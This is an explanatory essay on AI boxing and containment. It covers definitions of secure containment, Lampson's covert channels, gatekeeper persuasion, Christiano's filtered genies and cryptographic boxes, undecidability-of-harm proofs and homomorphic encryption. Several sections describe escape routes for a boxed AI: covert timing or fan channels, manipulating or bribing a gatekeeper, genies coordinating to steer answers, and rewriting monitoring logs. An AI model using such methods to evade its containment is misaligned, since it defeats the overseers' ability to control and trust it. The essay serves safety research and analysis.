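# AI Boxing: Definitions of Secure Containment and the Gap Between Theoretical and Feasible Schemes

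## What it means to put an AI in a box

AI boxing is the problem of running a possibly dangerous AI system inside barriers that let people test or use it but prevent it from acting on the outside world. Some barriers are physical, such as a locked room and a computer with no network connection. Others are software that limits which files, programs and machines the AI can reach. Most proposals concern an AI whose goals nobody has verified, often a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than the people who guard it. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as synonyms.

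*AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page by Bloom and Multicore on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), defines boxing as any attempt to isolate a powerful AI where it cannot interact with the world at large, except for limited communication with a human contact. This is more or less the common definition. A box therefore has to stop the AI from interacting with the world and from convincing its human contact to let it out.

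The rule against interaction is not enough by itself, because an AI is useless to its owners unless somebody reads its output. That person has keys, a phone and an internet connection, and the AI can make use of them all if it can change what the person believes. Security specialists call this social engineering, which means getting someone to break the rules by persuasion, deception, bribery or threat. Bloom and Multicore suggest that a boxed AI might offer its liberator enormous wealth or claim that it needs outside resources to cure all diseases. It could also correctly predict a disaster, then point out afterwards that it could have prevented the disaster if someone had released it. Locks and firewalls don't protect against these tactics, because their success depends on the reader, whom nobody can certify like a piece of hardware.

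### The confinement problem before AI

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before there were AIs that needed confining. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers ordinary programs on shared computers. One program, the customer, calls another, the service, and gives it private data. Someone else wrote the service, and the customer has no reason to trust it. Existing methods could stop the service from reading data without permission, but not from passing on the data it was given. Lampson noted that a leak is harder to detect than a malfunction, because a service that computes badly leaves wrong outputs as evidence, while a service that leaks generally leaves no sign. He called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and he wanted a solution that would hold for any program, including one written to leak.

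An information channel is any route by which what happens inside a box can make a difference outside it, and much of Lampson's note is a hunt for such routes. Some are obvious. The service can write the data to a file in its owner's directory, or send a message to another program that its owner controls. Others take more thought:

- The owner gets a copy of the bill for the service, so the service can encode data in the bill. Restricting the form of the bill cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but getting it to zero takes much more drastic measures.
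- Some systems do not let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The service can hold a file open to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0. An accomplice outside tries to open the same file and learns the bit from whether an error comes back. Two more files serve as clocks, one to announce that a bit is ready and one to confirm that the accomplice has it, and the two programs can then exchange a stream of any length.
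- The service can vary how much it calculates and how much it uses the disk. Another program on the same computer watches the machine speed up and slow down. The signal is noisy, but with a suitable code the data gets through however faint the effect is, provided that it is not zero.

Lampson used the term "covert channel" for a route that nobody built to carry information, such as the changing load. Unintended channels, whether they run through timing, heat or radio emission, are also called side channels. *The AI containment problem*, an essay on the website of the Institute of Art and Ideas, gives the example of an AI system that controls its processor's cooling fan and could use it to send Morse code.

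The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the service may not call any other program. Lampson dismissed this as "quite impractical", because even reading a disk or waiting for a turn on the processor involves the operating system, which can carry signals. So he allowed calls to programs the customer trusts and required every other program the service calls to be confined too. For the remaining channels he proposed masking, in which the customer, rather than the service, determines what goes into each channel, such as the amount on the bill or the load on the machine. The operating system then makes the service conform, if necessary by slowing it down or generating pointless disk traffic.

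In theory this is sufficient. But Lampson added that enforcement may take a lot of resources, and that a customer willing to accept some leakage can use fewer by limiting the capacity of the covert channels instead. He also doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and his six or seven examples were all the kinds he had been able to think of.

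Lampson wanted to keep secrets from third parties. He could safely leave one channel open, the one that delivers the answer to the customer, who is entitled to it. Later writers on AI boxing, however, worry most about that channel, because the person who receives the answer is the one at risk.

### From leaking programs to persuasive AI

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that confining a superhuman intelligence is "intrinsically impractical". Babcock and colleagues quote this phrase and accept it for the long run. The best-known form of the argument is a 2002 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. One speaker proposes to keep an AI in sealed hardware with a single communications channel to its programmers. The other replies that the quality of the seal hardly matters, because "Humans are not secure" and a mind that thinks faster and better than a human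 can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal.

Yudkowsky tried to settle the matter with role-plays in which one person played the AI and another the gatekeeper. "Gatekeeper" is now used for anyone who reads the AI's output or has the power to release it. Under his rules, the AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets it out. He grants, however, that a real AI could also escape without the gatekeeper realizing it, for example if the gatekeeper accepted a complicated blueprint for a manufacturing device or let the AI send requests to websites.

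In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described the ideal of a leakproof simulated world for AI, but conceded that such a world would leak if people could observe it and be pointless if they couldn't. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) sought to define Chalmers's problem formally and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment, with the fairly modest aim of delaying the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it. Babcock and colleagues describe part of his contribution as classifying levels of communication by how much information passes between the AI and its operators, and asking which questions are safe to put to the AI.

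Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied the oracle, a kind of boxed AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. According to *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, Nick Bostrom was the first to suggest the name. "Oracle" describes what the AI is for, while the box is whatever holds it to that role. *Thinking inside the box* covers physical security as only one of several methods of control, and it reports considerable difficulties even for a system this narrow.

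Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies boxing as a form of capability control, which limits what an AI is able to do, as opposed to motivation selection, which shapes what it is trying to do. Pablo, Leo and Gertler (2020) still refer readers to the book in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on boxing. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) uses the same division and describes boxing as physical or informational containment that limits the AI's sensors and actuators, and so what it can perceive and move. Boxing does not improve the AI's goals, so if the containment fails, the AI is as dangerous as it was when it was first confined.

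From 2016, the work turned towards engineering, particularly sandboxes, which are restricted software environments for running untrusted programs. Programmers used sandboxes long before applying them to AI, and a sandbox is the usual form of box in practice. Babcock and colleagues wrote their guidelines to help researchers build reliable sandboxes for "intelligent programs of all levels". They wanted to move containment from abstract theory into cybersecurity, where people can check a concrete design for vulnerabilities.

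### What the definitions rule out

People who agree that an AI should be in a box may still disagree about what the box has to achieve. The common definition bars the AI from affecting the outside world except through a human contact. The strictest version removes that exception, so the AI may not affect the outside world at all.

Pablo and colleagues define boxing less strictly, as constructing a powerful AI's environment so as to minimise its interaction with the outside world. Their definition sets no threshold of interaction below which a box counts as secure. This makes it easy to apply to real systems, which always interact a little, but it also means that a box that leaks badly can qualify if every available alternative leaks more.

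*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) bases its definition on a different concern. It requires that the AI be unable to tamper with anything without authorisation, and that its operators be able to trust what they observe. The definition is meant to support testing. In later guidelines, the same researchers call containment a tool for testing and developing AIs that have other, more robust safety properties, and say that it is not a long-term solution. An AI that could falsify its own test results would defeat this purpose even if it leaked no data. The requirement for trustworthy observation also fits poorly with the goal of cutting off interaction, because the builders must keep a channel open from the AI to the people watching it.

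*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) defines containment as any measure that restricts an AI's effect on the world enough to keep it from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. This is Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The paper uses a fault tree, a safety engineering diagram of which combinations of failures lead to an accident, to show how a superintelligence might cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold, and one of them is that containment fails and the AI gains this advantage.

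Barrett and Baum use "confinement" more narrowly than "containment". Confinement covers restrictions built into the AI's own hardware or software, such as a design that only answers questions, or complete disconnection from the world. Containment also includes measures that the rest of society takes, and "enforcement", which means using other AIs to hold the dangerous one in check. Some researchers have argued that connecting an AI to the world could make it safer in certain circumstances. Barrett and Baum reply that disconnecting it would still count as confinement, even if it didn't help.

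The strictest standard comes from cryptography. A 2010 proposal to run an AI only in encrypted form requires that its execution have no computationally detectable effect on the rest of the world. Roughly, this means that no observer without the secret key can tell whether the computer is running the encrypted AI or a harmless encrypted program of the same size. "Computationally detectable" allows a difference to exist, as long as finding it would take more computing than anyone could do.

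### One machine under each definition

Suppose a laboratory keeps an AI on a single computer in a locked room, with no network connection. Once a day the machine prints an answer on a sheet of paper, and one employee reads it.

The machine does not meet a definition that bans all interaction, because the printed sheet is an interaction. If the definition includes the usual exception for limited communication with a human contact, the machine meets the requirement on interaction. Whether it meets the requirement on manipulation depends on the employee and the AI, and knowing that the room is locked doesn't help us assess either.

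How much interaction counts as minimal depends on what the laboratory needs from the AI. A page of 3,000 characters, each drawn from about 100 printable symbols, can carry at most about 20,000 bits, while a yes or no answer needs only one. Even a machine that prints only yes or no may have a side channel. If the AI can choose which of the day's 1,440 minutes to print in, that choice carries about 10.5 bits, roughly ten times as much as the answer. Printing at noon every day closes this channel, which is an example of Lampson's masking. The machine can therefore come close to minimal interaction for a given purpose, but only until someone thinks of another channel to narrow.

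Locking the room does much less against tampering. Babcock and colleagues object that an air gap, meaning physical disconnection from every network, does nothing to protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring systems, or the hardware, in which an AI could leave lasting changes. If the program that logs the AI's behaviour runs on the same computer, the AI may be able to rewrite the log. The daily sheet does not violate the definition, since the laboratory authorised it, but the machine as described still does not meet the definition. To do so, it would need barriers inside the computer between the AI and whatever monitors it.

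Nobody can tell by inspecting the machine whether it prevents a decisive strategic advantage. It trivially does if the AI inside is weak. If the AI is a superintelligence, the outcome depends on what people do with its 365 answers a year, and might not be known for a long time. Even if the employee followed a printed instruction and thousands of people died, containment in Barrett and Baum's sense would still have held, provided that the AI had not gained the means to dominate the world. That definition is reasonable in a model of global catastrophe, but a laboratory deciding whether to switch the machine on would presumably want a stricter one.

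The machine fails the cryptographic standard because it prints in plain text and because its processor's power draw, heat and radio noise depend on what it is computing. Someone with good instruments could measure these signals and distinguish the AI from a harmless program without reading its output.

So the design guarantees very little against a superintelligence under any of these definitions, even though it is much stricter than most AI owners would accept.

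### Theoretical and feasible schemes

These definitions leave out money, time and anyone's willingness to use the box. This omission drew an explicit complaint in 2024 that the common definition frames boxing as a theoretical problem and ignores whether a solution would be viable in the real world. The complaint rests on a distinction between theoretical and feasible schemes. A scheme is theoretical if the argument for its security starts from stated assumptions and disregards cost and adoption. A feasible scheme is one that people could build, pay for and adopt in time for it to be useful. A single design can be both. A secure box could in principle be cheap, but computing on encrypted data, which is how the strictest standard is meant to work, costs far more than computing on plain data.

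Feasibility also depends on what the box is for. The printing machine needs an ordinary computer, a printer and a lock, so it is easy to build and pay for if the AI is small enough to fit on that computer. Getting organizations to adopt it is harder. A company that sells answers to millions of people cannot operate on one answer a day. A laboratory examining a new system before release might manage with a very slow channel, but at one answer a day a thorough examination could take years, and by then a competitor may have released something similar without a box.

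*The AGI Containment Problem* had anticipated part of the 2024 complaint, judging earlier schemes too burdensome for projects that face competition. A year later, Babcock and colleagues listed a secure but unusable container among the main risks to their own guidelines. They thought the likely causes were that it would not work with AI researchers' existing tools or would be too much trouble to configure. They thought it would be worse if a container were usable only up to a point, and a frustrated researcher then broke something critical to security to get around a limitation. This objection is stronger than the one about burden, because a box that its users have quietly disabled gives a false sense of protection that an unused box does not.

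One proposal is to grade containment as light, medium or heavy, so that a project can match the burden of containment to the risk. Heavy containment includes preventing the AI from sending any message complex enough to be used for social engineering.

Theoretical work on boxing is still useful. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, combines the known ideas about boxing into an idealised model of the best possible confinement, and regards even that as an additional safeguard, useful against some dangerous AIs. Such a model sets an upper limit on what boxing can achieve. If the best conceivable box cannot hold a certain AI, no feasible box will, and there is no need to work out what building one would take. But showing that a secure box could exist does not show that anyone can build it or would wait until it was ready.

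In 1973 Lampson proposed a compromise between the ideal box and a feasible one, which was to allow a leak of known and limited size. His customers could easily assess this compromise, since they could judge how much harm a few leaked bits of an account book would do. With an AI, the harm depends on what the AI persuades someone to do through those bits. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues still listed how much an AI may be allowed to communicate before its box stops being secure as a question for future research.

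## Limits that theory places on any box

Two arguments are meant to show that any box has limits, however much its builders spend on it. The first is that a useful box must let some information out. The second comes from computability theory, the study of which problems a program can solve at all, and concerns predicting whether an AI will do harm. Each proves something narrower than the impossibility of boxing, though people cite both as proof of that.

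### How much a useful box lets out

Chalmers's leakproof world was a simulation whose laws gave its inhabitants no way to affect anything outside it. People could create an AI there, watch it build smarter successors, and then decide whether to give any of them access to the real world. But what the watchers learn affects what they do, so every box faces the dilemma Chalmers conceded, that it must either have an information channel or be useless.

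An AI of any intelligence needs a channel out of its box to be useful, because that follows from what we mean by "useful". This doesn't show that the channel is dangerous, and the channel's size matters. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to leave its simulation almost certainly would, but he still recommended simulated worlds for early and weaker systems, since people could study them there for a while without giving them control over anything.

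The information an AI can send out of its box is usually measured in bits. With n bits an AI can choose among 2^n different messages, so 10 bits give it 1,024 messages and 20 bits about a million. Yampolskiy's idea of letting an AI answer only yes or no cuts each answer to one bit, but 1,000 answers still carry 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of ordinary text. If the AI can also choose among 1,024 distinguishable finishing times, each answer carries another 10 bits, which adds 10,000 bits over the whole series.

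Counting the bits an AI can output is useful mainly for judging whether people can plan a response to every possible message in advance and then stick to it. One bit allows two messages and 10 bits allow 1,024, which would be tedious but possible to plan for. With 1,000 bits, the number of possible messages has 302 digits, so somebody has to read whatever arrives and then decide how to react, which gives the AI a chance to persuade them.

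The number of bits does not measure harm, however. A single false "yes" to "Is this vaccine safe?" could kill many people, while a million random bits would do nothing. We therefore can't name a number of bits below which every box is safe.

### Asking questions that leave the AI no choice

An AI can also send many bits without having chosen them. Suppose someone gives the AI the product of two secret 1,024-bit primes and asks for the smaller prime. The answer is 1,024 bits long, but only one number is correct, and a simple program can check it by division. The AI can only supply that number or fail to, so it controls just one bit if the box always releases the result at the same moment.

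Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried to extend this advantage to problems with many correct answers in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010). He imagined a genie in a bottle with a filter on it. The genie is far cleverer than all human scientists together and determined to destroy civilisation, but it cares more about its own release than anything else. Its owner can destroy it or release it into another world. The owner asks it only for things a program can check, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics.

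Christiano's filter reports only whether it received a valid proof and doesn't release the proof itself. There may be a great many valid proofs, and the genie could pick one that also encodes a threat or manipulation. The filter accepts submissions for ten minutes, checks them, and reports the result at exactly ten minutes. The genie can't fake a "yes" because the filter requires a valid proof, and it can't signal through timing because the reporting time is fixed.

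The owner then recovers a proof from these one-bit reports, using a new genie for each question. The owner first asks for a proof one bit long, then two bits long, and so on until a genie finds one. The owner next asks for a proof of that length that begins with 0 and, if there is none, for one that begins with 1. The owner continues in this way to the last bit, freeing each genie that succeeds and destroying each one that fails. Because the rules of the search, rather than any genie, determine the result, it should be the shortest proof the genies can find and, among those of equal length, the first in alphabetical order.

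This takes about two questions per bit, which is too many for a long proof. Christiano's faster version first finds the right length by binary search. It then adds random constraints, each of which about half of all possible proofs satisfy. If 1,024 proofs are valid, ten constraints leave about one. A second binary search finds how many constraints to add. The filter can then release the surviving proof whole, because it is the only one the last genie could give. For a proof a trillion bits long, each search takes about 40 steps, so about 80 questions are enough.

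The scheme fails because a genie can still choose to answer "no", which lets the group choose the message. The filter can tell when a genie has found a proof, but it can't tell whether a silent genie was unable to find one or unwilling to show it. Suppose that the only valid answers are 0110, 1011 and 1100, and that 1011 harms the reader. An honest search arrives at 0110. But if the genie asked about answers beginning with 0 gives up its life by staying silent, the search moves on to answers beginning with 1, and the later genies can answer truthfully all the way to 1011.

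Christiano at first replied that no genie would make this sacrifice, since each cares most about its own fate. Commenters objected that very similar minds can predict one another and coordinate without communicating, and that an escaped AI might undo the punishment or offer rewards that outweigh it. One pointed out that anyone who can build an AI with a known goal that stays the same as it improves itself has already solved a large part of the safety problem. Christiano later added a note that the scheme doesn't work at all.

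The narrower rule of asking only for answers that are both unique and mechanically checkable still works for the prime factors, because a coalition of genies has only one correct answer to give. But few things people want from a superintelligence have this form. A request for a cancer drug has many possible answers, and a program can check only the constraints someone thought to write down. Christiano also conceded that removing the AI's influence is not enough if typical answers are dangerous, as they would be if almost every cure for cancer also wiped out humanity.

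Gödel's incompleteness theorem doesn't make a reliable filter impossible, although some commenters argued that it does. The theorem says that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. But a proof checker doesn't have to decide whether a statement is provable. It only tests each step of a finished proof, which a short program can do. Ordinary bugs are a more serious worry, and one commenter estimated that very good code has about one error in 10,000 lines.

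### Limiting what the AI knows

Chalmers wanted to stop information from leaking into the box as well. An AI that has read human texts can model its readers, and it might even infer something about its designers from the quirks of a simulated world.

Shovelain and Mckernon (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Boxing of Superintelligences*, develop this idea under the name "input boxing". They assume the worst case, in which the AI extracts everything that can be extracted from its data. Its information about the world comes from its initial state and its sensors, so the amount available at any moment is what it started with, plus what it has gathered since, minus what it has used up. The AI is boxed, however intelligent it is, if this amount is always less than the least information that any escape requires.

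A result by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd links information to control. Here entropy means uncertainty about a system's state, measured in bits, and controlling a system means reducing that uncertainty. They showed that each bit of information a controller gathers from a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could have without observing it.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had considered a similar limit and rejected it because of a counterexample. A short password can unlock a long message, so a few observed bits can greatly increase what an agent can do. Shovelain and Mckernon answer that the password helps only because the agent can go on to read the message, and the box limits that reading too. This seems right, but the limit then has to apply to everything the AI ever takes in, because a single opening to a larger store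 of data would defeat it.

A more serious problem is that Touchette and Lloyd's bound limits only the improvement over acting blind, and some harmful actions work blind. If a door is unlocked, an AI that pushes on every wall will get out without having learned anything about the building. Chalmers similarly worried that an AI might try escape strategies merely because somebody might have designed its world.

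Input boxing is also a poor fit for the AI systems built today. Developers train these on enormous collections of human writing, so they start with a lot of information about people and computers, which limiting their sensors afterwards does not remove. Even for an AI that began with nothing, nobody knows how to calculate the minimum information an escape requires, and sensors pick up more than their builders intend. Shovelain and Mckernon note that voices, magnetic fields and background radiation could affect the image from a low-resolution camera. They suggest withholding only hazardous information, which would be more practical, but they accept that this gives up the guarantee.

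### The proof that nobody can always predict harm

The argument from computability begins with the halting problem, which is to determine, given a program and its input, whether the program will finish or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no algorithm does this correctly in every case. If one did, somebody could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no algorithm always finishes with the right answer.

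*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, by Manuel Alfonseca and five co-authors, transfers this result to harm. They imagine a detector called Harm. It receives a program R and an input D, which for a superintelligence is the state of the world, and it reports whether running R on D would hurt people. Their proof that no such detector exists takes five steps:

1. Suppose that Harm exists, always finishes and is always right.
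2. Take any program T and any input I. We want to know whether T halts on I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then carries out HarmHumans, a routine that certainly harms people and takes a finite time.
4. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone by itself. If T halts, HaltHarm goes on to the second instruction and people come to harm. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never gets there.
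5. Give HaltHarm to the detector. A report of "harmful" means that T halts, and a report of "harmless" means that it doesn't. Harm has therefore solved the halting problem for T and I, and we could have picked any T and I. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm does not exist.

Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to settle since 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Let T search for a counterexample and stop if it finds one. A perfect harm detector would then settle the conjecture by inspecting a program of a few lines.

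Alfonseca and colleagues move from harm to containment by adding a definition and an assumption. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and that it can take at least one action like HarmHumans. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable.

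They also draw on Rice's theorem of 1953, which generalises Turing's result. It shows that any property of what a program does is undecidable if some programs have the property and others lack it. They argue that people may therefore be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. The theorem does not cover properties of how a program is written, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines, which anybody can check.

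### Predicting harm and preventing it

The proof is correct, but most box designs do not do what this definition requires. A steel door blocks harmful and harmless actions alike, without predicting what the program behind it will do. The definition excludes such a barrier because a control strategy must also allow every harmless action. Without that condition, the trivial strategy of never letting a program act would work for every program.

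Step 4 relies on T's isolation. T can't hurt anyone because it has no contact with the outside world, and the proof fails without that premise. Alfonseca and colleagues also say that the detector would have to simulate the AI without affecting the outside world. So an argument that people cite against boxes assumes that one can run any program in a perfect box. The proof applies when somebody wants to let an action through and needs to know whether it is safe.

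A controller could also take a middle course between blocking everything and judging perfectly, by allowing only actions that it can prove safe. It would refuse many harmless actions, but it would never allow a harmful one. The undecidability theorem does not forbid this, because it rules out only a detector that makes no mistakes in either direction. The 2021 version of *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* acknowledges that approximate solutions are possible, with at best an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. The 2016 version has the same proof without this concession. Neither version separates false alarms from missed harms, although false alarms are expensive and frustrating while a single missed harm from a superintelligence could be irreversible.

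Such a controller brings back Chalmers's dilemma in a milder form. A box that refuses any action it can't prove safe may refuse nearly everything, and its owners will then want to relax the rule. How serious this problem is depends largely on how many useful actions have safety proofs that people can find, and we can't get that number from computability theory.

Well before the 2021 paper, which quotes him, Yampolskiy concluded from the difficulty of verification that an AI should "never be let out of the confinement 'box' regardless of circumstances." This advice makes sense only if the box can contain the AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), he says that limits on an AI's capabilities, including boxes, are temporary at best, and that partial safety is not enough where human extinction is possible.

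The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) uses "uncontainability" to mean that if a superintelligence chooses to harm people, it cannot be stopped "by recognizing the intent ahead of time". The theorem supports that definition, although the name suggests much more. Haider, a philosopher writing later, goes further, concluding that the halting problem, Gödel's theorem and related results together prove containment impossible. But she defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, so her argument does not apply to a barrier that works without predictions.

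### Arbitrary programs and particular AIs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) within weeks of the journal article. The response objects that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, whereas people who build an AI need to know about only one. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers have also proved that particular operating systems do what their specifications require.

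Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves as intended, works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that a superintelligence can't belong to such a class, because it has to take in the state of the world and help with problems like epidemics and climate change. They therefore assume that it can run any program. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that even very difficult real problems are not arbitrary ones.

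The assumption that the AI is a universal machine supports more of the argument than CSER allows. If a single fixed AI would run any program it was given and then do harm once the program finished, nobody could decide in general which inputs make it harmful, so restricting the question to one AI would not help. But the assumption is still too weak for the conclusion, because what an AI can compute doesn't settle what it will do. An AI that runs any program on request and never harms anyone afterwards is also universal, and "harmless" is the right verdict on it for every input. Alfonseca and colleagues support their assumption by quoting Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER uses the same remark against them, since few people would call such a man unpredictable in principle.

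The paper's own example, the busy beaver, also shows both how hard such problems can be and that particular cases can be solved. A busy beaver is a machine with a given number of internal states that starts on a blank tape, writes as many symbols as any such machine can, and then halts. Recognising busy beavers is undecidable in general. The five-state record holder writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. In 2021 nobody knew whether it was a busy beaver, because about 40 other five-state machines had resisted analysis, even though such machines are far simpler than any AI. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that no five-state machine that halts runs for longer. The problem was always solvable for five states, but solving it took years of work on individual machines.

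Yampolskiy accepts that CSER's kind of objection is right in theory. He quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that we would be "toast" if we had to control a machine from outer space, but that we can design our own machines. Yampolskiy answers that in practice we probably won't. He notes that a leading machine learning conference draws more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100, which makes safety researchers about 1% of the field. If each of them is ten times as productive as other researchers, they have roughly a 9% chance of building the first general AI. This leaves about a 91% chance that humanity has to deal with what he calls an arbitrary AI.

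The figure is very rough. It uses workshop attendance to measure who cares about safety, and it assumes that each researcher's chance is proportional to output. It also depends on a change in the meaning of "arbitrary", which in Rice's theorem means that a method must work for every possible program, but in Yampolskiy's estimate means that nobody designed the AI to be easy to verify. Such an AI is still one program, and the theorem doesn't imply that this program can't be analyzed.

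His practical worry is still reasonable. Developers train today's large neural networks instead of writing out their logic, and they understand the result much less well than they understand a train scheduler. This makes the networks much like Russell's machine from outer space. CSER also grants that a complex AI could be unpredictable in practice and that this could be a great source of risk. Both sides therefore expect complex AI to be hard to predict, but they disagree about whether a theorem makes this inevitable.

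### Limits on memory and time

Unlike Turing's machines, real computers have limited memory. A computer with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m states. If it gets no new input and runs for more steps than that, it must return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. An observer could therefore find out whether any program on it halts by waiting long enough.

This makes the problem decidable, but it is still hard. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Checking every state of an AI that fills a data centre is infeasible, so any workable proof would have to exploit some structure in the program.

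Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, examines whether safety becomes decidable when machines are finite. The preprint responds to a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to restrict AI to designs that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that safety is decidable for one fixed finite system, but in the worst case the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems. If a single check has to cover all finite systems, the problem becomes undecidable again, by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

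According to Gumbau Mezquita, a general AI needs this wider kind of guarantee because it can modify itself and nobody knows which finite system it will become, so a certificate for its current version would not cover later ones. Using another AI to inspect it doesn't help, in his view, because the inspector would also have to be a general AI. He counts boxing among the measures that must sacrifice generality, speed of verification or an exact guarantee.

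But a box can keep the hardware fixed. An AI that rewrites its own code changes the contents of memory but not its size, so a machine with m bits still has at most 2^m states. As long as the barriers stop the AI from acquiring more hardware or moving to another computer, all its possible successors are limited to those states. Deciding what they can do inside the machine is then possible in principle, but takes far too much computation to be feasible.

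A time limit makes the question easier still. If a laboratory switches the machine off after an hour, it only needs to know whether the program T in the proof finishes within that hour. It can find out by running T for an hour on an isolated copy of the machine. This avoids the halting problem, but it doesn't reveal what people outside will do after reading an hour's worth of output.

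## Cryptographic boxes

Lampson knew of no rigorous way to find every channel out of a computer, so anyone who builds a box by closing channels one at a time may miss one. A cryptographic box is meant to make that search unnecessary by running the AI only in encrypted form, on a machine that does not hold the key. The machine's heat, timing and radio noise should then reveal nothing about what the AI is computing. If this works, one mathematical argument covers every channel, including those nobody has thought of.

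### Computing on data that stays encrypted

With ordinary encryption, people have to decrypt data before they can compute with it. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets anyone compute with encrypted data without the key, and the result is also encrypted. Craig Gentry found the first such scheme in 2009.

A toy version needs only whole numbers. The key is a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, the owner takes a random multiple of 101, adds a small random even number (the noise), and then adds the bit:

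- 1 becomes 7 × 101 + 6 + 1 = 714
- another 1 becomes 12 × 101 + 4 + 1 = 1,217
- 0 becomes 9 × 101 + 8 + 0 = 917

To decrypt a number, the owner divides it by 101 and looks at the remainder. An odd remainder means 1 and an even one means 0. For example, 714 leaves 7, so it decrypts to 1, and 917 leaves 8, so it decrypts to 0.

Someone without the key adds 714 and 917 to get 1,631. The owner divides this by 101 and gets a remainder of 15, which is odd, so the answer is 1. This is the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 exactly when they differ. Multiplying 714 by 917 gives 654,738, which leaves a remainder of 56. This is even, so the answer is 0, the AND of the two bits, which is 1 only when both are 1. XOR, AND and the constant 1 are enough to build any logic circuit, so someone without the key can run any program on bits they can't read.

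But the noise grows with each operation. The product of 714 and 1,217 leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by 101, which correctly decrypts to 1. If the stranger multiplies by 1,217 again, the noise reaches 175, which is larger than the key. Dividing by 101 then leaves 74, which decrypts to 0, although 1 AND 1 AND 1 is 1. Gentry solved this by giving the machine an encrypted copy of the key and having it run the decryption under encryption. This produces a fresh encryption of the same bit with less noise, without revealing the bit or the key to the machine. The machine can repeat this step for as long as the calculation lasts.

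To hide a program as well as its data, the owner encrypts the program and feeds it to a public interpreter. An observer can't see which branch the program takes either. If an encrypted bit c determines whether the result is x or y, the machine computes both, then combines them as c·x + (1 − c)·y. It carries out the same operations in the same order whether c is 0 or 1, so an observer learns only the program's length and the number of steps the machine ran.

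Anybody could guess the key 101, so the security of most real schemes depends on a harder puzzle, Learning With Errors (LWE). *TAPAS* (2025), a collection of datasets for attacking LWE, defines it as follows. The attacker sees many lists of numbers **a**, each with a number b = **a**·**s** + e, where **s** is the secret, e is a small random error, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by some q. For example, if q = 17 and **s** = (3, 5), the list (2, 4) gives 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 9, and an error of 1 makes b = 10. Without errors, two such equations would normally be enough to find this secret by school algebra, but each step of the algebra magnifies the errors. For hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows a fast method, even on a quantum computer. LWE is called a lattice problem because the attacker has to find a point on a lattice, a regular grid in many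 dimensions, after the errors have moved it slightly.

### Christiano's scheme

Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed to run an AI this way shortly before he wrote about genies and filters. He imagined a self-improving AI called Hal that nobody could show to be safe. Hal might still be clever enough to design an AI that people could certify as friendly, which in the vocabulary of the time meant reliably good for humanity. The scheme goes as follows:

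1. The owner encrypts Hal and all the data it may need, and keeps the key somewhere else.
2. A computer runs Hal under encryption for a set time. Hal can write to an output channel, but whatever it writes is encrypted too.
3. The owner deletes Hal and keeps the encrypted output.
4. A simple program, the arbiter, checks under encryption whether the output is the code of a certifiably friendly AI. Its verdict is a single encrypted bit.
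5. The owner decrypts that bit. If the answer is no, the owner decrypts nothing else.
6. If the answer is yes, the computer runs the new AI, still encrypted, and the owner decrypts only what the new AI outputs.

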